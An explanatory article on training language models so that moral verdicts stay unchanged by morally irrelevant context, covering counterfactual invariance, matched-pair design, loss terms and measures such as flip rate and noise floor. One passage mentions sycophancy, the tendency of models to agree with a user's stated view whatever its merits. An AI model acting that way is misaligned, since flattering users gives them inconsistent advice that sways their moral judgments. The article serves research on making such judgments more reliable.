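# Training language models to keep moral judgments unchanged by irrelevant context

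## What it means for a moral judgment to be counterfactually invariant

A judgment is counterfactually invariant to a feature of a case if changing only that feature would not change the judgment. The term comes from machine learning, where researchers first used the idea to test whether automated decisions treated demographic groups unfairly. A moral judgment about what somebody did should not depend on the order in which the options appear, or on a smell in the background. Language models often fail to meet this standard, but they can be trained to do better.

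Maya borrows a ladder from her neighbour. A rung snaps while she is using it, and she puts the ladder back in his shed without mentioning the damage. If the story adds that she smelled rotting rubbish on the way to the shed, the judgment of whether she acted wrongly should stay the same, because the smell has no bearing on what she owed her neighbour. If the story instead says that the neighbour already knew the ladder was broken before she returned it, a reader might well judge her less harshly, because her silence hid nothing from him.

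The story without the bins is the clean version of the dilemma, and the story with them is the altered version. They form a matched pair, two versions that differ only in the feature under study. The smell is an irrelevant feature, meaning a part of the prompt that the model's designers have decided should not affect the verdict, and the sentence that introduces it is a distractor. A change of verdict in the case of the informed neighbour, however, is legitimate sensitivity, a response to morally relevant facts, and training should preserve it. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested distractors like this one in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They put mild anecdotes, including some about foul smells, before moral questions, and the models' verdicts changed.

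This matters for a model that gives moral advice because the advice can sway users' judgments. If an irrelevant detail such as a smell can change the advice, two people with the same problem may reach opposite judgments without knowing why. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked ChatGPT in several wordings whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers both for and against. People who then read one of those answers tended to judge accordingly, and 80% of them believed they would have judged the same way without it. In their follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), 70% of participants approved of pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley when ChatGPT had advised it, against 27% when it had advised the opposite. Removing ChatGPT's reasons made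 no significant difference. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an experiment with 165 people, found that AI answers with explanations swayed moral judgments about as much as a human majority did. The evidence that advice changes behaviour is weaker. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, report that about 75% of participants said they had followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships, but so did nearly 60% of a control group that had only chatted about hobbies. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found no significant effect of advice on how much of a £97 lottery prize people gave to charity. *Tailored to you* (2026) also cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted badly justified moral advice. Still, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal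 guidance* (2026) found that roughly 6% of sampled conversations were requests for personal guidance, with ethics as one of nine domains.

### The definition

Write $x$ for the clean version, $x'$ for the altered version and $f$ for whatever turns a text into a verdict. Then $f$ is counterfactually invariant to the irrelevant feature if

$$f(x) = f(x')$$

for every $x$ and $x'$ that differ only in that feature. A single pair with two different verdicts is enough to refute invariance, while no finite number of agreeing pairs can prove it. The word "counterfactual" refers to the question behind the equation: what would the verdict have been if the bins had not smelled and all else had stayed the same? A person who has already judged Maya cannot come to the case fresh and answer that. With a model, one simply runs both prompts.

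A language model complicates this, because its answers are usually random draws. The model reads the prompt as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, the logit, for each token that could come next. Suppose the prompt asks for the letter A if Maya acted wrongly and B if she did not. Restricted to those two letters, the probability of the verdict "wrong" is

$$p(\text{A} \mid x) = \frac{e^{g_A}}{e^{g_A} + e^{g_B}}$$

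where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the two logits. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) uses the same formula for moral choices among three actions. If the clean version yields logits of 2.0 and 0.6, the probability of "wrong" is 0.80. If the smell lowers the logit for A to 1.1, the probability drops to 0.62.

Shaw and colleagues add up the probabilities of variants of the same answer, such as the letter A with a space in front of it or in bold. For choices between two actions, they also run each question with the options in both orders and average the results, so that a model's bias toward the letter A is not mistaken for a moral view. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) defines a more general sum, the "action likelihood", which is the total probability of all responses that mean the same choice. Nobody can list every such response, and some companies do not release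 token probabilities, so Scherrer, Shi and colleagues estimate it by drawing many answers, sorting them by meaning and counting. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, draw 60 answers per scenario, ten for each combination of three question wordings and two option orders. For a true probability of 0.80, that leaves a standard error of about 0.05. Sampling is also the natural method for a model that writes out its reasoning before the verdict, since the probability of the final letter depends on the reasoning that precedes it.

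For a model that samples its answers, invariance becomes a condition on probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x') \quad \text{for every verdict } y$$

Exact equality is unrealistic in practice, so *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) requires only that the two outputs differ by no more than a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$. Whether a judgment counts as invariant can depend on whether we compare labels or probabilities. If the probability of "wrong" drops from 0.80 to 0.62, the change exceeds any sensible tolerance, but "wrong" is still the likelier verdict. A much smaller drop, from 0.51 to 0.49, reverses the likelier verdict.

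*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows that matching probabilities is a weaker requirement than matching outcomes, with an example that carries over to the ladder. In the adapted example, a model has a hidden fair coin. On the clean version it answers "wrong" if the coin lands heads, and on the altered version it answers "wrong" if the coin lands tails. Each prompt yields "wrong" half the time, so the probabilities match, but for any given toss the smell reverses the verdict. In a real language model, the coin is the random draw that picks each token. That draw is not part of Maya's case, so equal probabilities are the reasonable standard for sampled answers.

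Users mostly want advice in sentences, not a multiple-choice letter. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the definition to open-ended answers. It requires the distribution over an answer's substance and tone to stay approximately the same, so a harmless rewording does not count as a failure. The paper's prompts differ in race or gender, and it does not test moral verdicts.

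### Origins in work on fairness

The idea goes back to Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. They call a prediction fair to a person if it would have had the same distribution had that person belonged to a different group:

$$P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid r, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid r, a) \quad \text{for every } y \text{ and } a'$$

Here $a$ is the person's actual value of the protected attribute (such as race), and $r$ is everything else on record about them. $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ is the prediction they would have received if the attribute had been $a'$ and their unobserved background had stayed the same. One of the paper's examples is about car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour therefore overcharges this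 group, even though it doesn't use race. In the linear version of the example, including race in the formula fixes this, because the formula can then separate a preference for red cars from aggressive driving.

Garg and colleagues applied the idea to text. They describe a classifier for toxic comments that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Their test swaps one identity word for another and compares the scores. This is a much narrower change than the one Kusner and colleagues had in mind, where changing a person's race also changes everything that follows from it, such as where the person lives. The ladder pair is of the narrower kind, since it doesn't require working out how Maya's life would have gone if the bins had been clean. Garg and colleagues also noticed that some swaps should change the score, because "That's so gay" is commonly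 an insult and "That's so straight" is not.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the general definition. It replaces the protected attribute with any variable $Z$ that should not influence predictions, and uses $X(z)$ for the text as it would have been if $Z$ had taken the value $z$. Invariance then means that the predictor gives the same output for $X(z)$ and $X(z')$, whichever two values $z$ and $z'$ we pick, except in cases of probability zero. For example, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a restaurant review should not change the predicted sentiment. When $Z$ is race or sex, the condition is the same as counterfactual fairness. The paper also derives training penalties that don't require matched pairs, but it leaves the analyst to judge which features belong in $Z$ for the problem at hand.

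The general definition can be very restrictive. Fawkes and Evans proved that when all the variables are discrete, the only invariant functions for almost every causal model are those that ignore everything $Z$ influences. If $Z$ influences everything, only constant functions are left, and these are useless for moral judgment. Matched pairs mostly avoid this problem because their writer holds the rest of the text fixed.

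### Accuracy, repeatability and agreement with people

A model can be invariant without being accurate. One that answered "not wrong" to every prompt would be perfectly invariant. It would clear Maya in both the clean and altered versions, but it would also clear people who had done far worse. Kusner and colleagues point out that their definition places no condition on how good the predictor is, and the same holds for moral verdicts. An accurate model can also fail to be invariant. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 clean dilemmas right and also 90 of the 100 altered versions. If it makes its ten mistakes on different dilemmas each time, 20 verdicts have changed even though its accuracy is the same.

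Repeatability is how consistently a model answers the same prompt. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tests that vary the input from tests that draw several outputs for one input, and only the former bear on invariance. A model might condemn Maya ten times out of ten in the clean version and excuse her ten times out of ten once the bins appear. Its judgments are repeatable but not invariant, because the smell changes them. Another model might condemn her six times out of ten in both versions. Its probabilities could well be invariant, though a user who asks once gets something close to a coin toss. Scherrer and colleagues measure the two properties separately, using a model's average uncertainty under each wording of a question and the agreement of its answers across wordings. A model that scores low on both is confident under each wording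 but gives different answers to different wordings.

Agreement with people is also weak evidence that a model is invariant, because people are not invariant judges. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less so, although critics dispute the validity of such studies. Suppose that 80% of people condemn Maya in the clean version and 90% do after reading about the rubbish. A model that returned 0.80 and 0.90 would match them exactly but fail the invariance test.

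A model's agreement with people on unmodified scenarios is also weak evidence of how its verdicts will shift when the scenarios change. Sauter and Schirmer compared language models with 132 survey respondents on 20 scenarios, using morally relevant changes such as replacing strangers with one's own family. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the respondents on 65% of the unmodified scenarios, while a small open model, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, agreed on only 35%. But the small model's shifts tracked the respondents' shifts more closely for two of the three kinds of change. Twenty scenarios is a small sample for a correlation, so we can have little confidence in the exact ranking, but there is no sign that models that agree more with people on the unmodified scenarios also shift their verdicts more like people do.

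### Fine-tuning, loss functions and adapters

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A loss function defines the goal of training. It is a formula whose value is large when the model does badly and small when it does well. At each step, the training program works out which small change to the weights would lower the loss, and makes it. The usual loss for a labelled example is $-\log p(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the correct label. If the label for Maya's case is "wrong", the clean version, where the model gives that label a probability of 0.80, has a loss of 0.22, and the altered version, at 0.62, has a loss of 0.48.

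Designers who want something besides correct labels can add a term to the loss. Garg and colleagues minimise, in simplified notation,

$$\sum_x J(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_x |g(x) - g(x')|$$

where $J$ is the ordinary loss, $g$ is the logit behind the classifier's output and $\lambda$ sets how heavily a difference within a pair counts. With two possible answers, $g$ corresponds to the gap between their logits. That gap is 1.4 in the clean ladder story and 0.5 in the altered one, so the pair adds $0.9\lambda$ to the loss. The added term does not favour either version. Training could remove the difference by restoring the altered verdict to 0.80 or by dragging the clean one down to 0.62, and only the ordinary loss gives it a reason to prefer the former.

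Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, and low-rank adapters reduce the amount needed. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. An adapter leaves such a matrix $W$ unchanged and adds a correction, so that the model computes with $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. Fine-tuning changes only $B$ and $A$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a shared inner dimension (the rank) of 16, $B$ and $A$ together contain 131,072, or about 0.8% as many. $B$ normally starts out as all zeros, so the model begins fine-tuning with exactly its old behaviour, and removing the adapter afterwards restores it. Although the low rank limits how training can change each matrix, it doesn't confine the change to moral questions, so an adapter trained on them is also active when somebody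 asks the model for a recipe.

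## Choosing the irrelevant features and writing the matched pairs

Designers must decide which features a verdict should ignore before training starts. That decision is a moral judgment, and they cannot get it from the training procedure. The extra term in Garg and colleagues' loss shrinks whenever the two versions of a pair get closer scores, regardless of how the versions differ. If a designer paired the clean ladder story with the one in which the neighbour already knew about the damage, training would teach the model to disregard what the neighbour knew, and the loss would fall just as it does when the versions differ in smell.

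Surveys also can't settle whether a feature ought to count, because they record only how people judge. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) raises a similar problem for Delphi, a model that learned from crowdsourced moral judgments. Delphi's developers called it a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it describes what people think. Talat and colleagues reply that a system which passes moral judgment on any situation is prescribing how to act, whatever its makers intended. They add that it may be impossible to determine in advance which context a moral decision requires. Shaw and colleagues, who reviewed their distractors by hand, concede that moral irrelevance is "highly subjective and contextual" and that they could not validate it for every purpose.

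### Can designers settle relevance in advance?

The case for a fixed list starts from the rule that a judge should treat like cases alike. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy reports that all sides accept a version of this rule: two cases can deserve different judgments only if they differ in some relevant way. But the two versions of a matched pair always differ, since one includes a smell. The rule is therefore grounds for faulting a change of verdict only once somebody has decided that the smell is irrelevant.

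Writing that decision down before anyone sees the model's answers also guards against special pleading. Dancy uses the term for people who make exceptions in their own favour, which is easy because one can always find some difference between the act in question and a plain duty. Developers can make similar excuses for their model. If the smell changes a verdict, they can always think of a reason it mattered (perhaps Maya felt too sick to look for her neighbour). Without a list, they could explain away every failure as subtle moral perception.

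Dancy is also the best-known critic of the idea behind such a list. He is a particularist, meaning he holds that moral judgment does not depend on general principles. His main argument is the holism of reasons, the claim that a feature which counts in favour of one act may count against another and make no difference to a third. In one of his examples, the fact that something looks red is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for somebody who knows they have taken a drug that swaps how red and blue look, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Dancy thinks moral reasons work the same way. Wiping the sweat from someone's brow is considerate, which is usually a reason to do it, but not when the person is sweating from torturing someone.

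If Dancy is right, the fact that a smell is irrelevant in one story doesn't show that smells are irrelevant in the next. If Maya smells gas in her neighbour's shed and walks away without telling anyone, the smell matters a great deal. Dancy allows that past cases can suggest what to look for in a new one, but he denies that a feature must matter in one case because it mattered in another, and the same reasoning applies to features that didn't matter.

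*Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) describes one reply, which is to write the exceptions into the rule. The fact that a remark is funny may be a reason to make it, but only if the audience will appreciate it, and perhaps not if it would also be offensive. If such conditions are few and regular, a principle can include them. The principle for smells might be that they are irrelevant unless they signal danger or affect what somebody knew or owed. Dancy objects that the list of exceptions has no obvious end. "I promised" becomes "I promised, and what I promised was not immoral", then "and nobody forced me to promise", and so on. This is a serious problem for a principle meant to cover every possible case, but much less so for a designer who has a few thousand dilemmas and can check the exceptions against each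 one.

Another reply concedes more to the particularist. *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons* (Cullity, 2002) examines a weak particularism on which some considerations favor an act in one case and count against it in another, while others always count the same way. Even Dancy grants that some reasons may be invariant, and denies only that morality depends on having enough of them. So designers can treat some features as always irrelevant without refuting holism. The order of the answer options is the clearest candidate, because it is part of the question and not part of what Maya did.

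For features that belong to the story, designers can use Dancy's own idea of a default. On this view, pain is bad by default, so an explanation is needed only when a pain is not bad. Designers can likewise treat smells as irrelevant by default. A reviewer who wants to exempt a pair must then name what makes the smell matter in that story, such as the fact that it is gas. If reviewers do this before they see any verdicts, the method still protects against special pleading and still respects the particularist's point that relevance depends on the rest of the case. However, somebody has to read the pairs, because designers must label pairs and not just features.

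Matched pairs do avoid another of Dancy's objections. He argues against testing a feature by imagining it as the only relevant one, which he compares to working out a footballer's contribution by imagining the match with no other players on the field. A matched pair keeps the other features of the case in place, but it shows the tested feature's contribution to that case only.

Physical distance to a victim is a harder case, because philosophers who have studied it disagree. Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that distance makes no moral difference to the duty to help. He allowed that we may be better placed to judge what a nearby person needs, but that is a difference in knowledge, which tends to go along with distance. Frances Kamm tried to remove such differences by using what are in effect matched pairs. In both versions of one of her cases, children are drowning,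 only you know about it, and putting $500 into a machine will certainly save one of them. The only difference is whether the children are near you or far away. Kamm concludes that the duty is stronger when they are near. A designer who lists distance as irrelevant sides with Singer, and the trained model would then apply his view for every user, probably without mentioning the dispute.

### Sorting the candidates

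Some of the features that researchers have tested are much safer to call irrelevant than others. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, altered 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They separated changes that preserve the dilemma, after which one could reasonably expect the same verdict, from changes that add to it, which might justify a new verdict.

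The safest features to vary are option order, the placement of instructions, and other details of how the question is presented. Varying the wording is slightly riskier because a paraphrase can accidentally change a fact.

Incidental mood is also fairly safe if the distractor is mild, but it matters who has the experience. When Shaw and colleagues asked a model which action it would take, they put the anecdote before the scenario, so that both happened to the same "you". When they asked it to judge somebody else's conduct, they put the anecdote in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's message, so that it happened to the judge. In the ladder story, if Maya smells the bins, a reader might wonder whether nausea explains why she left in a hurry. This problem doesn't arise if the judge smells them instead.

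Van Nuenen and Sachdeva class a change in the narrator's point of view as one that preserves the dilemma. They acknowledge, however, that retelling a story in another voice can subtly alter how much control people seem to have, how prominent their intentions are and how close they seem to one another, all of which can be morally relevant. In one of their examples, a post about a gaming chair that the narrator received from a former boyfriend or girlfriend, the third-person version changes "my ex" to "their partner". Whether the couple has split up may well matter in an argument over who should keep the chair.

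Demographic features need more care than they usually get. Maya's race doesn't affect what she owed her neighbour, although race would matter in a dilemma about a racial insult. Age is often relevant, because most people would expect less of Maya if she were eight.

The user's own opinion is a natural candidate because of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user's view whatever its merits. If a user tells the story and adds "I think she was wrong", the comment gives no new fact about the ladder. But users often give information along with their opinions, and then the two are hard to separate.

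Some of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's additions are not clearly irrelevant. In one, after the narrator describes rejecting a gift from her husband, the altered version adds "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way". The sentence may only make her look bad, or it may be evidence about the act, because somebody who has done this before probably knew how he would feel. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that a model that changes its verdict here could be responding sensibly to new information or merely to how the narrator presents herself.

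Two of their other cues raise different problems. "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" is testimony, which could carry some weight if those people know things the post leaves out. "I don't think I did anything wrong here" reports no new event, but it may reveal a lack of remorse, which arguably bears on the narrator's character and hardly at all on whether the act was wrong. Designers therefore need to fix the exact question before they sort cues by relevance, because a sentence can be irrelevant to "Did she act wrongly?" but relevant to "How much should we blame her?"

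### Invariant, dependent and agnostic pairs

With only two labels, "relevant" and "irrelevant", designers would have to take a side on every such case. Demir and colleagues use three. Their 2,582 pairs are requests for advice or information that differ only in race (black or white) or gender (female or male), and each pair gets one of these labels:

- Invariant pairs should receive the same advice, with the same depth, tone and assumed ability, although names and pronouns may differ. An example is a request for cooking instructions from a black or a white user.
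- Dependent pairs are those where the attribute changes what a correct answer contains. This happens when one version is factually impossible, when the answer must list different people (notable female or male filmmakers, for instance), when the attribute matters for judging somebody's health or another risk, or when the request is about resources that are not the same for both groups.
- Agnostic pairs are those where a tailored answer and a neutral one are both reasonable, such as advice before a blind date.

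Of the 2,582 pairs, 1,737 are invariant, 379 are dependent and 466, or 18%, are agnostic. Labelling the agnostic pairs invariant would penalise a model for sensible tailoring, and labelling them dependent would penalise it for a good neutral answer. Demir and colleagues apply their invariance objectives only to the invariant pairs.

For moral verdicts, designers can also use the agnostic label when they don't know whether a feature is relevant. Kamm's case of the near and distant children should get this label unless the designers are willing to defend Singer's view or hers, and so should the admission about past behaviour. The risk is that designers will label every hard case agnostic to avoid deciding it. A model could then look invariant because the test set has no hard cases left, so anyone who publishes a flip rate (the share of pairs whose two versions receive different verdicts) should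 also publish the share of pairs they labelled agnostic.

Demir and colleagues admit that their labels encode "contestable normative claims". Positively framed requests are invariant by default. To label a pair dependent, the reviewer must cite the specific content that should differ, and cases that remain undecided become agnostic. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that demographic details should matter. One invariant pair is about how a black or a white person can reach a long-term savings goal. A model that mentioned black-led financial institutions only to the black user would violate the label, yet some users might find that information helpful, and it is arguably a resource that differs between groups. Reasonable people could also disagree with labeling gift recommendations agnostic but a question about which Disneyland rides a ten-year-old boy or girl would enjoy invariant.

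GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, assigned the labels by applying a written policy that the researchers had developed with domain experts. This makes the labelling cheap and probably fairly uniform, but not neutral. The policy contains the moral decisions, and a model that applies it consistently will also repeat the policy's mistakes. Demir and colleagues decided to release the pairs without their evaluation rubrics and dataset splits, to avoid presenting the labels as ground truth.

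### Writing the pairs

Shaw and colleagues' work on mood distractors provides most of a usable procedure. The first and last steps below are additions to it.

1. Fix the question and write down the default label for each feature, with any exceptions already known. For the ladder story, the question is whether Maya acted wrongly, and the default for smells is "invariant unless the smell signals danger or affects what somebody knew or owed".

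2. Take the distractors from a source that has nothing to do with the dilemmas. Shaw and colleagues used a database of short first-person stories that readers had rated from 1 to 9 for valence, or how pleasant they were. Scores of 1 to 4 counted as negative, 4 to 6 as neutral and 6 to 9 as positive. From a similar collection of images, they took the ten with the highest valence, the ten with the lowest and the ten closest to the median.

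3. Remove whatever could matter morally. The researchers discarded stories about extreme events such as a death in the family, because these could plausibly excuse someone from their usual duties. They also discarded stories that taught a moral lesson or changed mood partway through. Among the images, they excluded people, animals and extreme scenes such as a nuclear explosion, which left things like beautiful scenery, a wall and some garbage. The final set had 60 distractors, ten for each mood in each medium.

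4. Match the voice of the dilemma. Shaw and colleagues rewrote the stories in the second person, because their scenarios address the reader as "you".

5. Put some time between the distractor and the dilemma. They joined the two with the word "Later", which makes it less likely that a reader will take the anecdote as part of the same events. Maya might pass the bins on her way to work, and later return the ladder.

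6. Combine distractors and dilemmas, and then read the combinations. Shaw and colleagues paired every distractor with every dilemma. For MoralChoice, a dataset of 1,367 short scenarios with two possible actions each, 30 texts produce 41,010 altered versions. A check of 30 texts is not a check of 41,010 combinations, and this is where the particularist objection has practical force. In one of the negative texts, a drunk man at a train station staggers up to you and grabs your sleeve. That is harmless before a dilemma about tax. Before a dilemma about whether to help a stranger in the street, it might be a reason for caution. Where nobody can read everything, designers can at least sort the dilemmas by subject and read a sample from each combination of subject and distractor.

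7. Keep all versions of one dilemma on the same side of the split between training and test data, as Demir and colleagues do. Otherwise the test will include stories that the model has already seen in training.

This procedure inserts ready-made text, but changes of wording or point of view require rewriting the dilemma itself, and only a language model can do that at a useful scale. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with strict instructions for each type of edit. It could delete one non-essential sentence (no more than about 10% of the text), change exactly one trivial detail such as the weather, or insert one irrelevant sentence of at most 20 tokens. For changes of point of view, it had to keep the activities, settings and relationships the same and stay as close as possible to the original length. They left Gemini out of the set of models they tested, in case a model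 judges its own prose differently.

Two reviewers then audited 100 of the rewrites. They answered five yes-or-no questions about each one: whether the core conflict was intact, whether the intended feature had changed, whether anything else had changed, whether the text was coherent, and whether it passed overall. Both reviewers found the core conflict intact in all 100, and both passed 94 overall. These are good results, but with no failures in 100 random cases, the true rate of rewrites that lost the core conflict could still be as high as about 3%, or about 900 of the nearly 30,000 in the study.

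The answers on unintended changes are less reassuring. One reviewer flagged 19 rewrites and the other flagged 8. They gave the same answer in 75 cases out of 100, which means that both flagged only one of the 26 rewrites that either flagged. Two people flagging at random would overlap about as much. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the disagreements as limited to minor matters such as shifts in tone, awkward sentence placement and details out of context. That may be right, but when the aim is to train a model to ignore one feature and nothing else, an audit needs to catch unintended changes. A better audit would ask reviewers to write down each change they notice and then discuss the ones that only one of them saw.

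### How pairs go wrong

The worst fault in a pair is a leaked moral fact, which is an unintended difference that bears on the verdict. One of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's deletions removes a sentence giving the narrator's age, height and weight. Most posts could lose those details without harm, but this post was about body image, so they could be central to the dispute. Additions can also cause leaks. "Maya hurried past the stinking bins" adds haste as well as a smell, and the haste makes her silence look less deliberate. To find leaks, designers can give both versions to a reader who doesn't know the purpose of the pair, and ask them to list every difference and how it might change what people knew, intended, caused or owed.

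Any people in the distractor deserve particular attention. Shaw and colleagues found one small model, Qwen3-4B, speculating in its written reasoning that an earlier experience with an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood and so affected the decision. A distractor without people gives a model less to speculate about.

A change in length is much easier to detect, by counting tokens, but it can be hard to avoid. The example texts that Shaw and colleagues print are each well over a hundred words long, while a MoralChoice scenario has one short sentence of context. If adding such a text changes the verdict, the cause could be its unpleasant mood or its length. Their neutral distractors, such as a story about somebody patiently brushing out an elaborate hairdo after a party, help separate the two. If the model gives one verdict after that story and another after an unpleasant story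 of similar length, length is not the explanation. The ladder set needs a neutral version too, perhaps one in which Maya passes a row of parked cars.

Implausible text is a problem because readers assume that people mention things for a reason, and models' replies probably reflect the same assumption. One of Demir and colleagues' prompts includes a question about the role of "the male change management executive". Hardly anybody would put it that way unless they thought gender mattered, so a comment on gender in the model's reply is partly justified. In Shaw and colleagues' forum experiment, joining the anecdote to the instructions produces the sentence "Later, you are a tool for evaluating moral dilemmas", which doesn't follow naturally from a story about breakfast. To check plausibility, researchers can show readers each version without its partner and ask whether a real person might have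 written it. Demir and colleagues used their reviewing model to check whether each prompt sounded natural and could be answered.

The same reading will catch accidental ambiguity, a problem that Talat and colleagues raise for any system that judges situations from short descriptions. If the designers turn Maya's neighbour into a woman, "She put the ladder back in his shed" becomes "She put the ladder back in her shed". The shed could now be Maya's own, in which case she has not returned the ladder.

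The table applies the three labels to the ladder story. The question is always "Did Maya act wrongly?", and each row changes one thing in the clean version.

| Change to the clean version | Kind of feature | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer "not wrong" comes first | Option order | Invariant | The order is part of the question and not of the case |
| Maya passes rotting rubbish earlier that day | Incidental mood | Invariant | The smell has no bearing on what she owed her neighbour |
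| Maya smells gas in the shed and tells nobody | Smell | Dependent | The smell signals danger, so she now has a duty to warn him |
| Maya tells the story herself, with the same facts | Point of view | Invariant | Only the voice changes, provided that she adds no remorse or excuses |
| The story gives Maya's race | Demographics | Invariant | Race does not affect the duty to own up to damage |
| Maya is eight years old | Demographics | Dependent | People hold young children less responsible |
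| The user adds "I think she was wrong" | User's opinion | Invariant | The opinion contains no new fact |
| Maya has returned broken things before without a word | Past behaviour | Agnostic | It may show that she knew better, or it may only make her look bad |
| The neighbour will next use the ladder abroad, where Maya could still phone him | Physical distance | Agnostic | Philosophers disagree about whether distance weakens a duty to protect someone |
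| The neighbour already knew that the ladder was broken | Knowledge | Dependent | Her silence hid nothing from him |

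## Measuring how far judgments shift before training

Before developers train a model to ignore smells or option order, they need to measure how much those features already change its verdicts. They can use the results to decide which distractors are worth training on and as a baseline for judging the trained model. The measurement is easy to get wrong because a model's verdicts can vary between runs of the same prompt, and because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

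### Flip rate, average size and net shift

If a smell changes the label in 14 of 100 matched pairs, the flip rate is 14%. The measure is easy to understand, and it works for models whose makers don't release token probabilities. But if researchers compare only the more likely label in each version, the flip rate misses shifts like the ladder story's drop from 0.80 to 0.62.

Two other measures use the probabilities themselves. Let $p_i$ be the probability of "wrong" in the clean version of dilemma $i$, and $p'_i$ the probability in the altered version. Over $n$ dilemmas,

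$$\text{average size} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |p'_i - p_i| \qquad \text{net shift} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p'_i - p_i)$$

Suppose mentioning a smell raises the model's probability of "wrong" from 0.55 to 0.75 in one dilemma and lowers it from 0.65 to 0.45 in another. The shifts are +0.2 and −0.2, so the net shift is 0 and the average size is 0.2, or 20 percentage points. The net shift alone would suggest that smells don't affect the model's judgments. The flip rate is 50%, because only the second dilemma's probability crosses 0.5.

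The net shift still shows whether a distractor makes a model consistently harsher or more lenient. It requires a direction that means the same thing in every dilemma, such as "toward the verdict 'wrong'" or "toward following the rule". Dilemmas in which both options break a moral rule have no such direction, so Shaw and colleagues report net shifts only for dilemmas with a clearly preferable option.

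### The noise floor

Random sampling will give some pairs different verdicts even if the distractor has no effect. The noise floor is the flip rate between repeated runs of the same prompt. If the flip rate for smells is 14% and the noise floor is 6%, the smells can account for about 8 percentage points.

This subtraction is only as good as the match between the two figures. Take a single dilemma with two possible verdicts, and run each version once. The verdicts differ with probability $p(1-p') + p'(1-p)$. Two runs of the clean version differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two runs of the altered version with probability $2p'(1-p')$. Subtracting the average of those two noise terms gives

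$$p(1-p') + p'(1-p) - \big[p(1-p) + p'(1-p')\big] = (p-p')^2$$

The excess flip rate is the square of the shift in probability, averaged over dilemmas. In the ladder story, the two versions get different verdicts 42.8% of the time and the noise averages 39.6%, so the excess is about 3 points, although the smell moved the probability by 18 points. An excess of 8 points could mean that the smell completely reverses the verdict in 8 of every 100 dilemmas, but a small excess could also come from moderate shifts in many dilemmas. Researchers should repeat the altered version as well as the clean one, because subtracting only the clean version's noise would make the excess in the ladder story look like 10.8 points, and could make it negative for a distractor that makes the model more decisive.

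Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely token, does not reliably remove the noise. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of general judging tasks rather than moral dilemmas, found that verdicts changed over ten identical runs at temperature zero 1.1% of the time for Claude 4.6 Opus, 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and 11.7% for Grok-4.1 with reasoning. When the researchers swapped the order of two opposing arguments, GPT-5.2 changed its verdict in 2.9% of cases. This rate can't be compared directly with the 6.4%, because verdicts have many more chances to differ across ten runs than across two.

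*MAWILE* (2026) reports how often a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, changed its judgment when comparing two texts. Repeated calls disagreed 5.3% of the time, and edits that preserved meaning changed the judgment 10.5% of the time, so about half of the apparent sensitivity to edits was noise. These were not moral judgments either.

The average size of shift also has a noise floor, because absolute differences caused by chance don't cancel out. Suppose the true probability of "wrong" is 0.80 in both versions, and researchers estimate it from 60 sampled answers for each, the number Sauter and Schirmer drew per scenario. The two estimates will differ by about 0.06 on average by chance. Reading the probabilities from the logits avoids most of this problem. Otherwise, researchers can estimate the noise by measuring the clean version twice and comparing the results.

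### Option order and confidence intervals

A model's preference for the first answer listed can look like an effect of the distractor if the two versions list the answers in different orders. This preference can also hide a real effect by pushing both probabilities close to 1. The usual remedy is to average over both orders, which takes four prompts per pair.

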